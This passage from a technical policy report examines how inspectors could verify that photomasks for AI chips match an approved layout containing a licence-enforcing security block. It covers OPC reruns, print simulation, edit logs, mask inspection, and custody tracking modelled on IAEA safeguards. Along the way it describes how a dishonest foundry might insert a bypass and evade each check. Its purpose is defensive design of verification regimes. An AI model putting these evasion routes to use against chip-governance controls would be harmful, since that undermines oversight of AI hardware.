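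The Freescale engineers in Design & Reuse propose filtering the XOR differences by size. Software shrinks each difference by a distance Z on every side, which deletes anything narrower than 2Z, and then grows what remains back to its original size. An empty result means that every difference was OPC-sized. This works when corrections are much smaller than the smallest legal shape, as they are on a chip's thick upper metal layers. But the 3 nm layouts that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues corrected have gaps of only 14 to 28 nm between the ends of wires. With Z set at 8 nm, the filter would delete a patch of metal that bridged a 14 nm gap.

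The inspector also cannot approve a mask pattern for the security block once and look for it in later chips. *MaskOpt* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training mask-correction software, notes that the best mask shape for a cell changes with its neighbours, and even between chips made on the same process. A hard block with an identical layout in every chip will therefore have different shapes on every mask set.

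### Rerunning the conversion

The inspector could run the foundry's own software on the approved layout and check that it produces the same mask data. Chip companies already do part of this. In the Freescale account, the mask team requires the designers to repeat the layer combinations and compare the results, and it doesn't build the masks until the designers approve. One reason is that the mask team may pick up the wrong file when a designer has released the same layout several times. An inspector could check the data during the same pause, but the designer's approval can't replace the inspector's, because the designer may be cheating.

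Repeating the full conversion exactly is harder. Conventional OPC software processes edges one after another, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the order affects the result, so even a symmetrical pattern can get an asymmetrical correction. Rounding also makes a shape's correction depend slightly on where it falls on the calculation grid. The foundry would have to record the software version, models, recipe (the instructions that control OPC), type of computer and how the chip was divided into tiles. The inspector should run the same job twice before relying on the method. If the two outputs match bit for bit, a later mismatch is evidence of a change; otherwise, the inspector has to allow a tolerance.

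Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, of Nvidia and imec, report that their software on graphics processors ran 34 times faster on average than conventional software on ordinary processors, and 14 times faster when they corrected for three focus settings at once. These are Nvidia's figures for its own product, and the test area was less than 3 per cent of the example die. Rerunning only a random sample of the chip would save more time but would often miss small changes. If a bypass altered three of the 48,000 windows in the example, a 10 per cent sample would include at least one only 27 per cent of the time.

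The more serious weakness is that a match proves only that the mask data follow from the layout and the recipe. A recipe is a program, and a dishonest foundry could add an instruction that deletes one shape whenever a certain pattern appears. The rerun would delete the same shape, so the two outputs would still match. An inspector who relies on this method therefore has to audit the recipe as well as rerun it.

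### Simulating what the masks will print

A simulation predicts what the corrected mask shapes will print. The inspector can then compare the prediction with the approved layout without knowing how the foundry arrived at the shapes. Foundries already run a similar check after OPC to find patterns that will print badly.

For a point r on the wafer, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate the brightness as

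I(r) = D × Σₖ λₖ |O ⊗ Φₖ|²

Here O describes the light leaving the mask, D is the exposure dose, and each Φₖ, with weight λₖ, is one component of the blur caused by the lens and light source. Convolution, written ⊗, applies the blur. The software blurs the result again to imitate the resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, and predicts an edge wherever the brightness then crosses a threshold. After retargeting, an etch model has to convert this outline into the final shape of the wire.

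The predictions have errors of a few nanometres. In De Bisschop's example from the 20 nm generation, the resist model predicted the gaps between the ends of wires to within 2.5 nm for 96 per cent of the patterns used to fit it, but for only 85 per cent of a separate test set. He also warns that a low average error can hide a complete failure on a small group of patterns, and a cheat would look for such a group.

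However, the inspector only needs to check which wires connect, not whether every wire has the right width. The software can merge the predicted outlines from all the masks for a layer, extract a netlist as LVS does, and compare it with the reference netlist. Small errors then matter only if they create or break a connection. For sensitive places, such as the enable wire and the read-only memory, the inspector can use slower, more exact simulators, which De Bisschop says handle areas a few micrometres across.

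The full-chip check should take much less computing than the original OPC run. Imaging often takes about half of OPC's run time, so in a 16-step loop one image takes roughly 3 per cent. Simulating three focus settings would take around 10 per cent, and changing the dose needs no new image because it only scales the brightness. The inspector should check a range of focus and dose settings, since the mask doesn't fix either. A dishonest foundry might design a gap that stays open at the normal dose and closes at a slightly different one, so that one mask could print both a compliant chip and a bypassed one. The rest of the chip would have to survive the same change in dose, which limits how large the change could be.

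The simulation also depends on an accurate model. The optical part comes from physics, but engineers fit the resist part to measurements of printed wafers, and De Bisschop writes that the resist part is guaranteed only for the wafer layers, resist process, scanner settings and mask type used in the fitting. A foundry could supply a false model that predicts an added bar is too thin to print, when it would print as a wire on the real wafer. To guard against this, the inspector could choose some test patterns, ask for the model's predictions, and compare them with measurements from a test wafer.

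Fracturing and mask error correction come after OPC, so the inspector also needs to check the file that goes to the mask writer. Fracturing barely moves edges, so an XOR with a tolerance of about a nanometre is enough to check that step. If the foundry has also corrected for mask errors, the inspector needs a model of the mask-making process to predict the finished mask, and then compares that prediction with the shapes in the simulation. Once the writer's files pass, the inspector can commit to them with a hash tree, as with the layout.

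Of the three methods, simulation is the best main check. It can catch a deliberate change in the recipe, which a rerun would repeat, and it requires fewer of the foundry's secrets.

### Logging every edit

A foundry could also keep a tamper-protected record of everything its computers do to the file. *Fab Forensics*, a 2010 paper by Bloom, Narahari and Simha from George Washington University, proposes a scheme to help foundries catch dishonest employees. Each workstation gets a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds a secret signing key and a few registers. During a session, software can change one of these registers only by having the TPM append new data to the current value and store the hash of the result. The final value therefore depends on every entry and their order, so nobody can remove an entry undetected.

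The scheme works as follows:

1. The designer sends the encrypted layout to the editing workstation. The TPM hashes the logging software before it starts, then adds the hash of the layout.
2. The software records each edit with the employee's login, the workstation's location and the time. When the employee saves the work, the TPM adds the records to the chain and signs the result. The workstation sends the records and signature to the designer, who recomputes the chain to check them.
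3. The conversion workstation checks that signature and continues the chain. It makes a digest (a compact summary) of the mask geometry and sends a signed copy to the designer and the mask printer.
4. The mask printer checks the digest, adds a serial number for the production run, and sends the designer a final signed record.

The masks then print the final hash on every chip. The hash can be a visible pattern in an unused area, which the designer reads by imaging the chip, or the contents of a read-only register, which the designer reads through one of the chip's pins. For the register, the designer leaves a gap in the wire for each bit, and the foundry adds small rectangles to a mask to close the gap for each bit that is 1.

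Printing only the final hash shows that something changed but not who changed it. To identify the person, Bloom and colleagues would also print 16 bits for the login, 8 for the location, 32 for the time and 256 for the hash. At 312 bits per entry, three entries would take an estimated 936 transistors, not counting the circuit that reads them, which is a negligible fraction of a chip with 80 billion transistors. They don't determine what kind of geometric digest would work best, and they acknowledge that a resourceful attacker might find the printed hash and etch over it.

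The scheme assumes that individual employees might cheat but the foundry's owner won't, because the owner has legal and financial obligations to customers. It also assumes that a dishonest employee can replace software but can't open the computer and tamper with the hardware. Under those assumptions it works well. For example, if an employee swaps the file after the last recorded edit, the new file's digest won't match the chain.

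A regime that inspects foundries can't assume the owner is honest, and a dishonest owner could defeat the scheme in several ways. The foundry supplies the hash that identifies the approved editing software, so the owner could approve a program that records one edit and makes another. The owner also controls the computers, and Bloom and colleagues note that TPMs are not designed to resist physical attack, so the owner could feed one the records of an honest session while a different machine prepared the real masks. Most simply, the owner could make a second mask set on equipment with no TPM and copy the printed hash from the first. The log would then accurately describe the first set but not the second.

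*Fab Forensics* treats the designer as the victim and has the designer check the records, but under a mandate the designer might be colluding with the foundry. The inspector would therefore have to receive the records, choose the approved software and supply the security hardware. Bloom and colleagues suggest a secure coprocessor as a stronger but more expensive alternative to a TPM. Even that would cover only the machines the inspector knew about.

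Logging is still a useful supplement. At an advanced foundry, OPC changes nearly every shape in one automated run, so the log should record the software version, the recipe and the hash of the input file. An inspector needs this information to repeat the run.

### What the foundry has to reveal

| Material | Checks that need it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for combining layers | Rerun and simulation | Fairly low, since Freescale's designers received them |
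| Optical, resist and etch models | Rerun and simulation | High, since they describe how the factory's process behaves |
| OPC recipes and software | Rerun | Very high, since they contain both the foundry's methods and the software vendor's |
| Mask data and job deck | Rerun and simulation | Very high, since they contain the whole chip and the foundry's corrections |
| Edit records | Logging | Moderate, since they identify employees and their work |

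A foundry is unlikely to let these files leave its premises. It would be more practical for the inspector to work there, on an offline computer that both sides have examined, and take away only the results and the root of the hash tree. The foundry could also encrypt its models so that the software could run them without displaying them. The inspector could then judge a model only by testing its predictions.

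One inspection wouldn't cover a chip's whole production life, because foundries replace worn masks, as NDIA notes. If the factory has changed its resist or scanner settings in the meantime, it may need a new OPC model, which would produce different mask data from the same layout. Even with the same model, a replacement mask needs a new job deck if its maker shifts the pattern to avoid defects in the blank plate. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron says in the Semiconductor Engineering discussion that makers of masks for the most advanced scanners have to map each blank's defects so that they can avoid them. A mismatched hash on a replacement may therefore have a legitimate cause, and the inspector would have to repeat the simulation for that mask to find out.

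## Inspecting the finished masks

A mask can be wrong even if the data is correct, because someone could give the mask writer a different file or change the pattern while repairing the mask. Mask shops already inspect masks for accidental faults, because the scanner (the lithography machine that exposes the wafer) copies any serious fault into every die it prints. The inspection machines can also find deliberate changes, but only if the inspector controls the data they use.

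### How mask shops look for defects

An inspection machine slides the mask under a magnifying lens, records an image strip by strip, and searches the image for faults. The Japanese toolmaker Lasertec (2026) sells machines with several modes. Die-to-database inspection compares the mask with its design data. Die-to-die inspection compares adjacent copies of a die on the same mask. Single-die inspection looks for faults within one die without an outside reference. A mask for a very large AI chip has only one die, which rules out die-to-die inspection, so a thorough check has to use the design data.

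The inspection machine records a slightly blurred picture of the mask, but the design data are a list of shapes, so software has to calculate the picture that a perfect mask would give. According to *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* (2023), curved mask shapes make this calculation slower.

Many mask inspection machines, including the Teron series from the American company KLA, are optical and use 193 nm light. This light blurs some details on the masks for an advanced chip's finest layers, which the scanner prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. "Actinic" machines avoid this by inspecting the mask with EUV light too. Lasertec (2025) says it launched the first one for patterned masks, the ACTIS A150, in 2019.

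In *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography*, Min, Sung and colleagues (2024) tested this machine on memory and logic patterns and reported 4.7 times better resolution than with 193 nm light. Unlike the 193 nm machines, it can also inspect an EUV mask through its pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the pattern. Industry specialists surveyed in *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) predicted that actinic inspection would cover 63 per cent of EUV masks in 2026, up from 30 per cent in 2023, which would still leave more than a third without it.

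Electron beams resolve the finest detail but scan slowly. *Applicability of e-beam mask inspection to EUV mask production* recommends them for single-die masks, which depend on die-to-database comparison, where resolution matters most. Toolmakers have built faster machines with many beams, and some leading mask shops use them.

Published inspection times are scarce. In *Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection* (2020), KLA engineers Juschkin, Wack and Westphal estimate that inspecting an EUV mask means recording at least 20 to 30 trillion pixels and detecting more than 1,000 photons in each. They assume five hours per mask, or about 1.4 billion pixels a second, but this is a planning assumption, not a product's measured speed. Lasertec says its newer A200HiT runs three times as fast as the A150 but doesn't say how many hours an inspection takes. For much coarser masks, from 90 to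 250 nm processes, Lasertec's quickest time is 22 minutes.

### Supplying an independent database

None of these modes reliably detects an alteration that is already in the data used to make the mask. Suppose a dishonest foundry adds a shape that ties the enable signal high, then makes the mask from the altered file. In die-to-database mode, the shape is in both the image and the data, so the two match. In die-to-die mode, every copy of the die has the shape, so the copies match too. Single-die mode is also unlikely to flag the shape, because it looks like any other piece of wire. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could add harmful circuits directly to mask layout files with very little time or knowledge of the original design.

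If the inspector supplies the data instead, the machine reports a defect when the foundry writes an altered pattern, because the extra shape is in the image but not in the data. The right file to supply is the corrected mask pattern that passed the simulation check, because the mask writer's own file may include further corrections for mask-making errors.

A bypass is a large defect by the standards of mask inspection. Juschkin and colleagues calculate how much light a machine needs to find flaws that change the width of a printed line by 10 per cent, whereas a bypass must completely make or break a connection. A patch that bridges a 14 nm gap on the wafer is 56 nm long on the mask, and the KLA engineers modelled the detection of a flaw only 26 nm across. However, a flaw too small to report might close a gap that the approved pattern only just keeps open, so the inspector's simulation should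 allow for mask errors up to the machine's detection limit.

The inspector also has to control how the inspection runs:

- Just before the run, the inspector computes the hash of the file on the machine and checks that it is the right one.
- The machine scans the whole patterned area, since operators can tell it to skip regions.
- The inspector reviews every reported difference, including those that the mask shop would accept as harmless.
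- The inspection happens after the last repair, because a tool that can remove a stray speck can also remove a shape.

According to Juschkin and colleagues, a mask shop normally inspects a mask after writing it, again after repairing and cleaning it, and once more after fitting the pellicle. The chip factory then inspects it on arrival and at intervals afterwards. The mask shop's last inspection suits the inspector best because nobody should need to touch the pattern after that. For an EUV mask, this inspection requires an actinic machine. With only an optical machine, the inspector would have to check the mask before the pellicle goes on and then watch someone fit it.

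Waiting to inspect the masks until they reach the chip factory could be a mistake. KLA lists die-to-database comparison, which checks a mask against its design data, as a feature of its mask-shop machines, but it lists only single-die and multi-die methods for the Teron machines it sells to chip factories.

The foundry or mask shop owns the inspection machine and could alter its software to ignore one place on the mask. To test for this, the inspector could secretly change a few dozen shapes in the supplied data, including some near the enable wire and the read-only memory, and see whether the machine reports them all. Software that hid only one particular shape would still pass, so the inspector should also take the raw images of the most sensitive areas and analyse them on a separate computer. Min and colleagues use machine learning to improve the comparison with the database, but if the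 mask shop trained such software on images of the suspect mask, the software might learn to treat an alteration as normal.

An EUV mask can also print a fault that is absent from its pattern. The mask reflects light from a stack of very thin films under the pattern, and a tiny bump or pit in the stack can disturb the reflection. Deliberately placing such a flaw in the right spot would be very hard, but the possibility is another reason to inspect the most important layers with actinic machines, which detect these flaws.

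### Which layers to inspect

The simplest rule is to inspect every mask. Skipping some is reasonable only if the skipped masks could not hide a bypass. Random sampling also works badly here. If one mask in a set of 80 has been altered, an inspector who picks 20 at random has only a 25 per cent chance of including it.

A better method starts from the circuit. Using the approved netlist, the inspector lists every gate and wire that can affect the enable signal or the licence counter, and notes which layers they occupy. A new connection to a wire has to touch it, either on the wire's own layer or through a vertical connector directly above or below. If the listed gates and wires use the base layers and the lowest eight of 19 metal layers, the inspector needs the masks for the base layers, those eight metal layers, and the eight connector layers that join them to each other and to the ninth.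 The other 11 metal layers and 10 connector layers can't touch the circuit directly.

The upper layers deliver the security block's power and clock signal, so an inspector can safely skip them only after confirming from the design that the compute cores stop whenever the block loses either one.

The designer can make the sensitive area smaller. *T-TER* (Trippel and Shin, 2019) warns that a malicious circuit of only two gates can completely undermine a chip's software security. It surrounds the most important wires with guard wires, so nobody at the foundry can run a new wire to them or right beside them without disturbing the guards. The guards add about 1 per cent overhead. If a mandate required them around the enable wire, the inspector could concentrate on the layers that contain the wire and its guards. But the guards protect only the wires the designer chose, and someone could still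 alter the gates inside a core that respond to the enable signal.

The inspector can't skip the mask that sets the bits of the read-only memory. Inspecting only some of the masks is also enough when the others have already passed, such as when the foundry replaces a few worn masks.

### Printing a first wafer

Mask inspection doesn't show how the factory uses the mask. To check that, the inspector can watch the foundry print a first wafer and compare each layer with the approved layout before the next layer covers it. The real resist, exposure dose and etching all affect the printed layers, so the comparison would expose a false model that the foundry had supplied for the simulation. It also shows the finished wires on layers made by self-aligned patterning.

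Factories already check printed wafers for mask defects. KLA's Agera system, for example, looks for faults that repeat from one exposure to the next. A full comparison with the layout is much slower. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes*, traditional electron-beam tools can cover only a small fraction of a die or wafer. In the same article, Michael Yu of PDF Solutions, which sells software and services to chipmakers, says leading factories allow a little less than two hours for inspection between process steps.

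At 5 nm per pixel, one layer of the 800 mm² example die has 32 trillion pixels. Imaging it would take 89 hours at an assumed 100 million pixels a second. Imaging 10 mm², enough for the 2 mm² security block and parts of the enable wire, would take 67 minutes, which is within the limit. The foundry could avoid the limit by removing and scrapping one wafer at each of the 60 layers, but imaging a whole die on every layer would occupy one machine for more than seven months.

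A first wafer therefore supplements mask inspection. The inspector could image the sensitive areas on every layer, along with a few windows chosen at random. The wafer is evidence about the approved masks only if the inspector confirms that the scanner used those masks. The inspector should also record the dose and focus, since the foundry could change them after the test.

### Masks with more than one die

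The example die, at 25 by 32 mm, takes up 93 per cent of the largest field a scanner can expose (26 by 33 mm), which leaves only a narrow border for test structures and saw cuts. Smaller dies can share a field. Four dies of 12 by 16 mm would fit, for example, and they need not be identical. Chip companies sometimes put different designs on one mask to share its cost.

A dishonest designer could put a working licence check in three of the four dies and leave it out of the fourth. A quarter of the chips would be unrestricted, and an inspector who examined only one die would probably miss the omission. Die-to-die inspection helps because, once the inspector has compared one die with the independent database, the machine can compare the other three with that die.

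Scanners also have movable blades that block part of the exposure field. A mask for a small die could therefore have the approved pattern on one half and an altered version on the other, and the scanner's settings would determine which one printed. The inspector has to account for every pattern on the mask and check the exposure settings. This risk applies to some AI processors, such as AMD's MI455X, that combine many smaller dies in one package.

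### Half-size fields and larger masks

The newest EUV scanners have a higher numerical aperture (high NA), meaning their optics collect light over a wider angle and print finer detail. They shrink the mask pattern fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other, instead of fourfold in both, so a standard 6-inch mask prints a field of only about 26 by 16.5 mm. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026) explains that a large die then needs two side-by-side exposures, called stitching, which cuts one scanner model's speed from 175 to 125 wafers an hour.

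Intel already uses high NA for selected layers of its 18A process, according to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the scanners. ASML says designers can avoid stitching by fitting their designs within high NA's smaller field. If a die doesn't fit, its two halves have different patterns, so each stitched layer needs two masks. Wires that cross the join start on one mask and finish on the other, so neither mask alone shows whether they connect. The inspector has to simulate the two patterns together, with a small misalignment. A mandate could make this easier by requiring designers to keep the enable wire away from the join.

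High-NA masks also need better inspection machines. Liang, Miyai and colleagues (2024), in *Actinic mask inspection for the era of high-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet lithography*, explain that features on these masks are smaller than an ordinary EUV scanner can print in one exposure, in the direction where the pattern is shrunk fourfold. They report that an actinic machine with upgraded optics, light source and detector came out in 2023.

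Chipmakers plan to restore the full field with 6-by-12-inch masks. In September 2026, TSMC (2026) and ASML announced an initiative to set up a pilot line for these masks by 2031 and have them ready for advanced production by 2033. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* that Samsung and Intel also support the larger masks. TSMC intends to start high-volume production with high NA on 6-inch masks in 2030, so inspectors of very large dies should expect stitching for at least three years after that.

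A larger mask would remove the join, so a large die would again need only one mask for each exposure. It probably wouldn't shorten inspection, because one long mask has about the same area as two short ones. Tom's Hardware notes that the change requires new inspection equipment, mask writers and handling systems. A regulator that bought its own inspection machines around 2030 might have to replace or modify them a few years later.

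### How long inspection takes

An estimate for a full set requires several assumptions. Suppose a set has 80 masks, none of them for high-NA scanners:

- 25 EUV masks take five hours each to scan, the figure that Juschkin and colleagues use.
- 30 other fine masks take three hours each, which is a guess.
- 25 coarse masks for the upper wiring take 22 minutes each, Lasertec's figure for older processes.
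- Loading each mask and reviewing the differences takes another hour.
- The machines run 85 per cent of the time, the lowest rate that the KLA engineers consider acceptable for mask shops.

| Masks inspected | Number | Scanning | Loading and review | Total at 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 80 | 224 hours | 80 hours | 358 hours (15 days) |
| All except the upper wiring | 55 | 215 hours | 55 hours | 318 hours (13 days) |
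| Ten replacement EUV masks | 10 | 50 hours | 10 hours | 71 hours (3 days) |

The totals assume one machine running day and night. Four machines would finish the whole set in about four days. Skipping the upper wiring saves less than two days because those masks are the quickest to scan, so the inspector might as well check them too. If EUV scans took a third of the assumed time, the whole set would take about 11 days. If ten EUV layers moved to stitched high-NA exposures, the ten extra masks would add about three days. High NA might save some of that time where a single exposure prints a layer that would otherwise need several masks.

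Inspection takes fifteen days but need not delay production that long, because the inspector can check the masks in the order the factory needs them. Wafers take at least eight weeks to pass through the factory, and the factory adds the upper wiring last. If a later mask fails inspection, the foundry can hold the wafers while it replaces the mask.

The mask shop would inspect the masks anyway, so the simplest arrangement is for it to load the inspector's data for its own final inspection, with the inspector present. This also avoids extra handling, which a foundry could reasonably object to. Bright EUV pulses can damage a mask's reflective films, and Juschkin and colleagues want 25 inspections to change the reflectivity by less than 0.1 per cent. They also cite an optical machine that adds fewer than 0.1 particles to a mask per pass. At that rate, one extra pass for all 80 masks could add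 up to eight particles to the set, and on a single-die mask, one particle in the wrong place would spoil every chip.

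## Tracking the approved masks through the factory

Inspection shows that a mask had the right pattern on the day it was inspected. The mask then goes to a factory that may hold thousands of others, and the approval is useful only if the factory uses that same mask, unaltered, every time it prints that layer of the chip.

Most proposals for AI agreements start tracking later, with the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Six would track chip production and three would inspect factories, but no policy in the comparison concerns masks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring proved infeasible, but leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests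 that inspecting chip factories could reveal chips made without an agreed mechanism. Scher and Thiergart come closest to what masks need. They would have firms document every transfer and storage of chip components, and would check these records with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. An inspector can apply that idea to masks by borrowing from how factories already handle them and how nuclear inspectors track uranium.

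### What each step needs

Each step in a mask's life needs both a record and a physical control, because a dishonest foundry could falsify the record.

| Step | Record | Physical control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Serial number, blank plate used, hash of the writer's file | The inspector checks the hash at the machine |
| Inspection | Result, and a map of the mask's remaining small defects | The inspector supplies the reference data |
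| Shipment | Pod and seal numbers, sender, receiver, times | A seal on the outer pod |
| Storage | Slot, and every removal and return | A camera or seal on the store |
| Loading into the scanner | Mask, lot, layer, time, dose and focus | The inspector's own code reader and a camera |
| Cleaning | Reason, times out and back | Comparison with the earlier defect map |
| Protective-film replacement | Who did the work, and where | A full inspection through the new film |
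| Repair | Position of the repair, images before and after | A full inspection afterwards |
| Duplication | A new serial number linked to the same approved data | A full inspection of the new plate |
| Scrapping | Serial number, date, method | The inspector watches someone destroy the pattern |

### Barcodes, pods and stores

Mask shops write a barcode and a serial number on the border of a mask, outside the area that prints. The mask travels in a pod, a closed box with its own identity tag. An EUV mask travels in two pods, one inside the other. *EUVL mask dual pods to be used for mask shipping and handling* (Gomei, Ota and colleagues, 2007) proposes an inner pod that goes into the scanner's airlock with the mask still inside. The scanner pumps out the air and removes the inner cover just before it mounts the mask. *Evaluation results of a new EUV reticle pod based on SEMI E152* (Ota, Yonekawa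 and colleagues, 2010) tests a later version. Its base has a window for a data matrix symbol, a square barcode, so a machine can identify the contents without opening the pod. The design helps an inspector because nobody needs to touch a bare EUV mask between the mask shop and the scanner.

Factories also share a standard for tracking masks, SEMI's *Specification for Reticle and Pod Management (RPMS)*, or E109. It covers scanners, mask inspection machines and mask stores. According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, factories that use 300-millimetre wafers require it on all equipment that handles masks. The equipment reports the pod's identity to the factory's central computer, which confirms that the pod holds the right mask. The equipment can also lock the pod, and it reports the mask's location, how much it has been used, which lot it will print and each opening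 of the pod door.

A large factory stores its masks in a robotic warehouse. One such warehouse, Brooks' *GuardianPro-X*, holds up to 2,496 masks but only 68 pods, so most masks must be stored outside their pods, where a seal on the pod would not protect them. Silicon Saxony's *Reticle logistics automation* describes a store with up to 3,000 slots for pods. Seals could stay on during storage there, so an inspector should prefer that type. An 80-mask set would fill less than 3 per cent of its slots, so the foundry could reserve a section for approved masks.

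All of this equipment guards against accidents, such as an operator loading the wrong mask and ruining a lot. It identifies a mask by its barcode, which anyone who can write a mask can copy onto another one. Inspectors could better identify a mask by something its maker cannot easily copy, such as the defect map that makers of EUV masks already draw up for each blank plate. The arrangement of defects differs from plate to plate, so if the inspector records the map when approving the mask, anyone with a suitable inspection machine can later tell the approved plate from a copy.

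Factories inspect masks on arrival and at intervals afterwards, and these inspections are good times to confirm that a mask is still the approved one. According to *Best-practice evaluation-methods for wafer-fab photomask-requalification inspection tools* (2014), factories compare the arrival inspection with the mask shop's final inspection to find shipping damage, and later check for haze, a deposit that builds up on a mask in use.

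### Matching masks to lots

A wafer lot is beyond doubt only if the factory's records show an approved mask at every layer. Suppose a factory makes 400 lots (10,000 wafers) of the example chip in a year, using a set of 80 masks that each print one step. If the factory loads each mask once per lot, the scanner logs will have 32,000 entries, and a computer can compare every one with the list of approved masks.

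An inspector could compare usage counts across masks to detect a substituted plate. If someone printed one metal layer of 20 lots with a different plate, the count for that layer's approved mask would be about 9,500 wafers, while the counts for the masks above and below would be nearly 10,000. Factories also scrap some wafers and reprint others, which changes the counts, so the inspector would need those records too. Someone could make up the difference by running the approved mask over 500 scrap wafers, but that would take scanner time and leave its own traces.

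Falsifying the log would be easier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, calls the nuclear version of this problem "diversion into D" in its safeguards glossary. An operator removes some material and leaves the accounts unchanged, so the accounts are false but consistent. According to the glossary, inspectors can catch this only by measuring the containers. The equivalent for masks is checking which mask is actually in the scanner.

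Spot checks by a visiting inspector would not be enough. The agency estimates how many items it must check with the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D the number of false ones and β the chance of missing them all that the inspector will accept. With 32,000 loadings, 20 of them false, and a 5 per cent chance of missing them, n is 4,452, or about 12 checks a day. A person couldn't keep that up, but a code reader that belongs to the inspector, fixed at each scanner's loading port, could record all 32,000. The inspector would then have a second log to set against the foundry's.

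The barcode reader would still accept a copied barcode, so people have to check some plates against their defect maps. At nuclear fuel plants, the IAEA has operators send near-real-time production data to a "mailbox", and its inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. A foundry could similarly report which mask it will use for each lot before printing begins. An inspector who arrived that afternoon would know which plate should be in which scanner, and the foundry would have had no chance to adjust its report to the visit.

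### Seals and cameras in a clean room

Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge," an unbroken chain of evidence about an item from one inspection to the next. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes the traditional metal seal, in use since the 1960s. An inspector passes a wire around the closure of a container and snaps a copper cap over the ends. The cap and its base have unique marks on the inside. To check the seal, an inspector examines the wire, cuts it and takes the whole seal to headquarters. The agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021.

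An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container, but not that the contents were right when it was sealed. The inspector should therefore seal the mask's pod immediately after the last inspection, before leaving the room.

Some of these devices are unsuitable for clean rooms. Brooks's store keeps its masks in ISO Class 1 air, which contains at most ten particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger per cubic metre. *Enabling advanced lithography*, by the pod maker Entegris, warns that anything that touches a mask can damage it, so seals belong on pods and cabinets. The traditional metal seal is a poor choice even there, because cutting its wire sheds particles. It also contains copper, which chip factories keep away from unfinished transistors because it spoils them. The metal seal would suit shipping crates opened outside the clean room.

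The IAEA has begun to replace it with a seal that Nuclear Engineering International says is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. Inspectors use a handheld device with the new seal on site. Its materials are less of a problem for a chip factory, where pods already contain plastic parts. The seal should still go only on the outer pod, because Ota and colleagues' inner pod used a metal cover to reduce outgassing in a vacuum.

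An IAEA booklet describes another type, the COBRA seal, which uses a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable makes a unique pattern. An inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a picture from the day of sealing. The seal could work on a cabinet of spare masks that stays shut for months.

None of these single-use seals would suit masks in daily production. The example chip alone would need up to 32,000 new seals a year, almost twice the number that the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. An electronic seal that records each opening and closing would be more practical. The agency's booklet describes electronic seals that inspectors can check remotely and that work with video cameras. Their electronics would need a sealed case, and any foundry would want to test them before allowing them near a scanner.

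Cameras are easier to accommodate. A camera in a smooth, sealed housing touches nothing, and it can record a mask store's door and a scanner's loading port without showing the screens where engineers set up the process. The IAEA's "managed access" rules similarly let a state protect commercially sensitive information as long as inspectors can still do their job. The agency already runs 1,563 cameras and monitors 137 facilities remotely, according to a summary from the American Nuclear Society.

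Inspectors lose confidence when the chain of custody breaks. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and Georgia Tech notes that outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data to judge its nuclear programme. A break is easier to repair for a mask, because the inspector can examine the plate again. This takes about seven hours for an EUV mask, under the assumptions used earlier for inspecting a full set. But the new inspection can't show which plate printed the wafers during the gap, so the foundry should hold those lots until the inspector has examined a wafer from each.

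### Cleaning, repair and replacement

A mask leaves its normal routine whenever it needs maintenance, and some foundries send masks away for it. *Mask Cleaning & Replacement Services*, from the American mask maker Photronics, describes how technicians remove the old pellicle, clean the mask, inspect it, repair any damage, and attach a new pellicle, in that order. Because repair comes after the inspection, an inspector would have to insist on another full inspection at the end.

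A foundry will want to put a mask back into use as soon as its pellicle is replaced, without waiting for an inspector to check it. Compugraphics says in *Pellicle Replacement* that it offers a same-day service because a single damaged pellicle often stops a production line. The best answer is probably to keep an approved spare copy in a sealed cabinet, which the factory can use while the inspector checks the returned mask.

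Factories routinely copy heavily used masks so that several scanners can print the same layer, and a second production line needs a full set. They also replace masks frequently, since Entegris gives new EUV masks an expected shelf life of one to two years. Every copy needs its own inspection, even though it comes from approved data.

A foundry with two production lines could also try what nuclear inspectors call "borrowing", in which two sites show inspectors the same material. It could declare two approved mask sets but make only one, move that set to whichever line the inspector was visiting, and print with different masks on the other line. The IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting both sites at the same time or within a short period. An inspector who has recorded each plate's defect map would also notice that both lines had presented the same set.

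Inspectors need to track a worn-out mask until someone destroys its pattern. An approved mask prints only compliant layers, but a foundry that kept a retired set might need just one or two new masks to print a bypassed chip. Photronics reclaims the glass plates from old masks and says that this also protects its customers' designs. Reclaiming would also satisfy an inspector who identified the plate beforehand and saw afterwards that its pattern was gone.

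### In-house and outside mask shops

In November 2026, Tekscend, a Japanese merchant mask shop (an outside supplier) formerly called Toppan Photomask, described how chipmakers divide mask-making between their own shops and merchants. Memory chipmakers have long hesitated to let outsiders make sensitive masks, but AI demand and a capacity shortage are now pushing more work to merchants (Wang, 2026, *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*). The chipmakers still make their most advanced EUV masks in-house and outsource more conventional ones.

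Tekscend sells outsourced photomasks, and its account concerns memory chips, not the processors that a mandate would mainly cover. The division is also plausible for processors, since their designs are at least as sensitive. Tekscend's expansion in Texas is consistent with this division. BIC Magazine's *Tekscend Photomask lands $15.2M Texas Innovation Fund Grant for $223M expansion* reports that the plant will extend its capability to the 12 nm generation, several generations behind the 2 and 3 nm processes in the newest AI chips.

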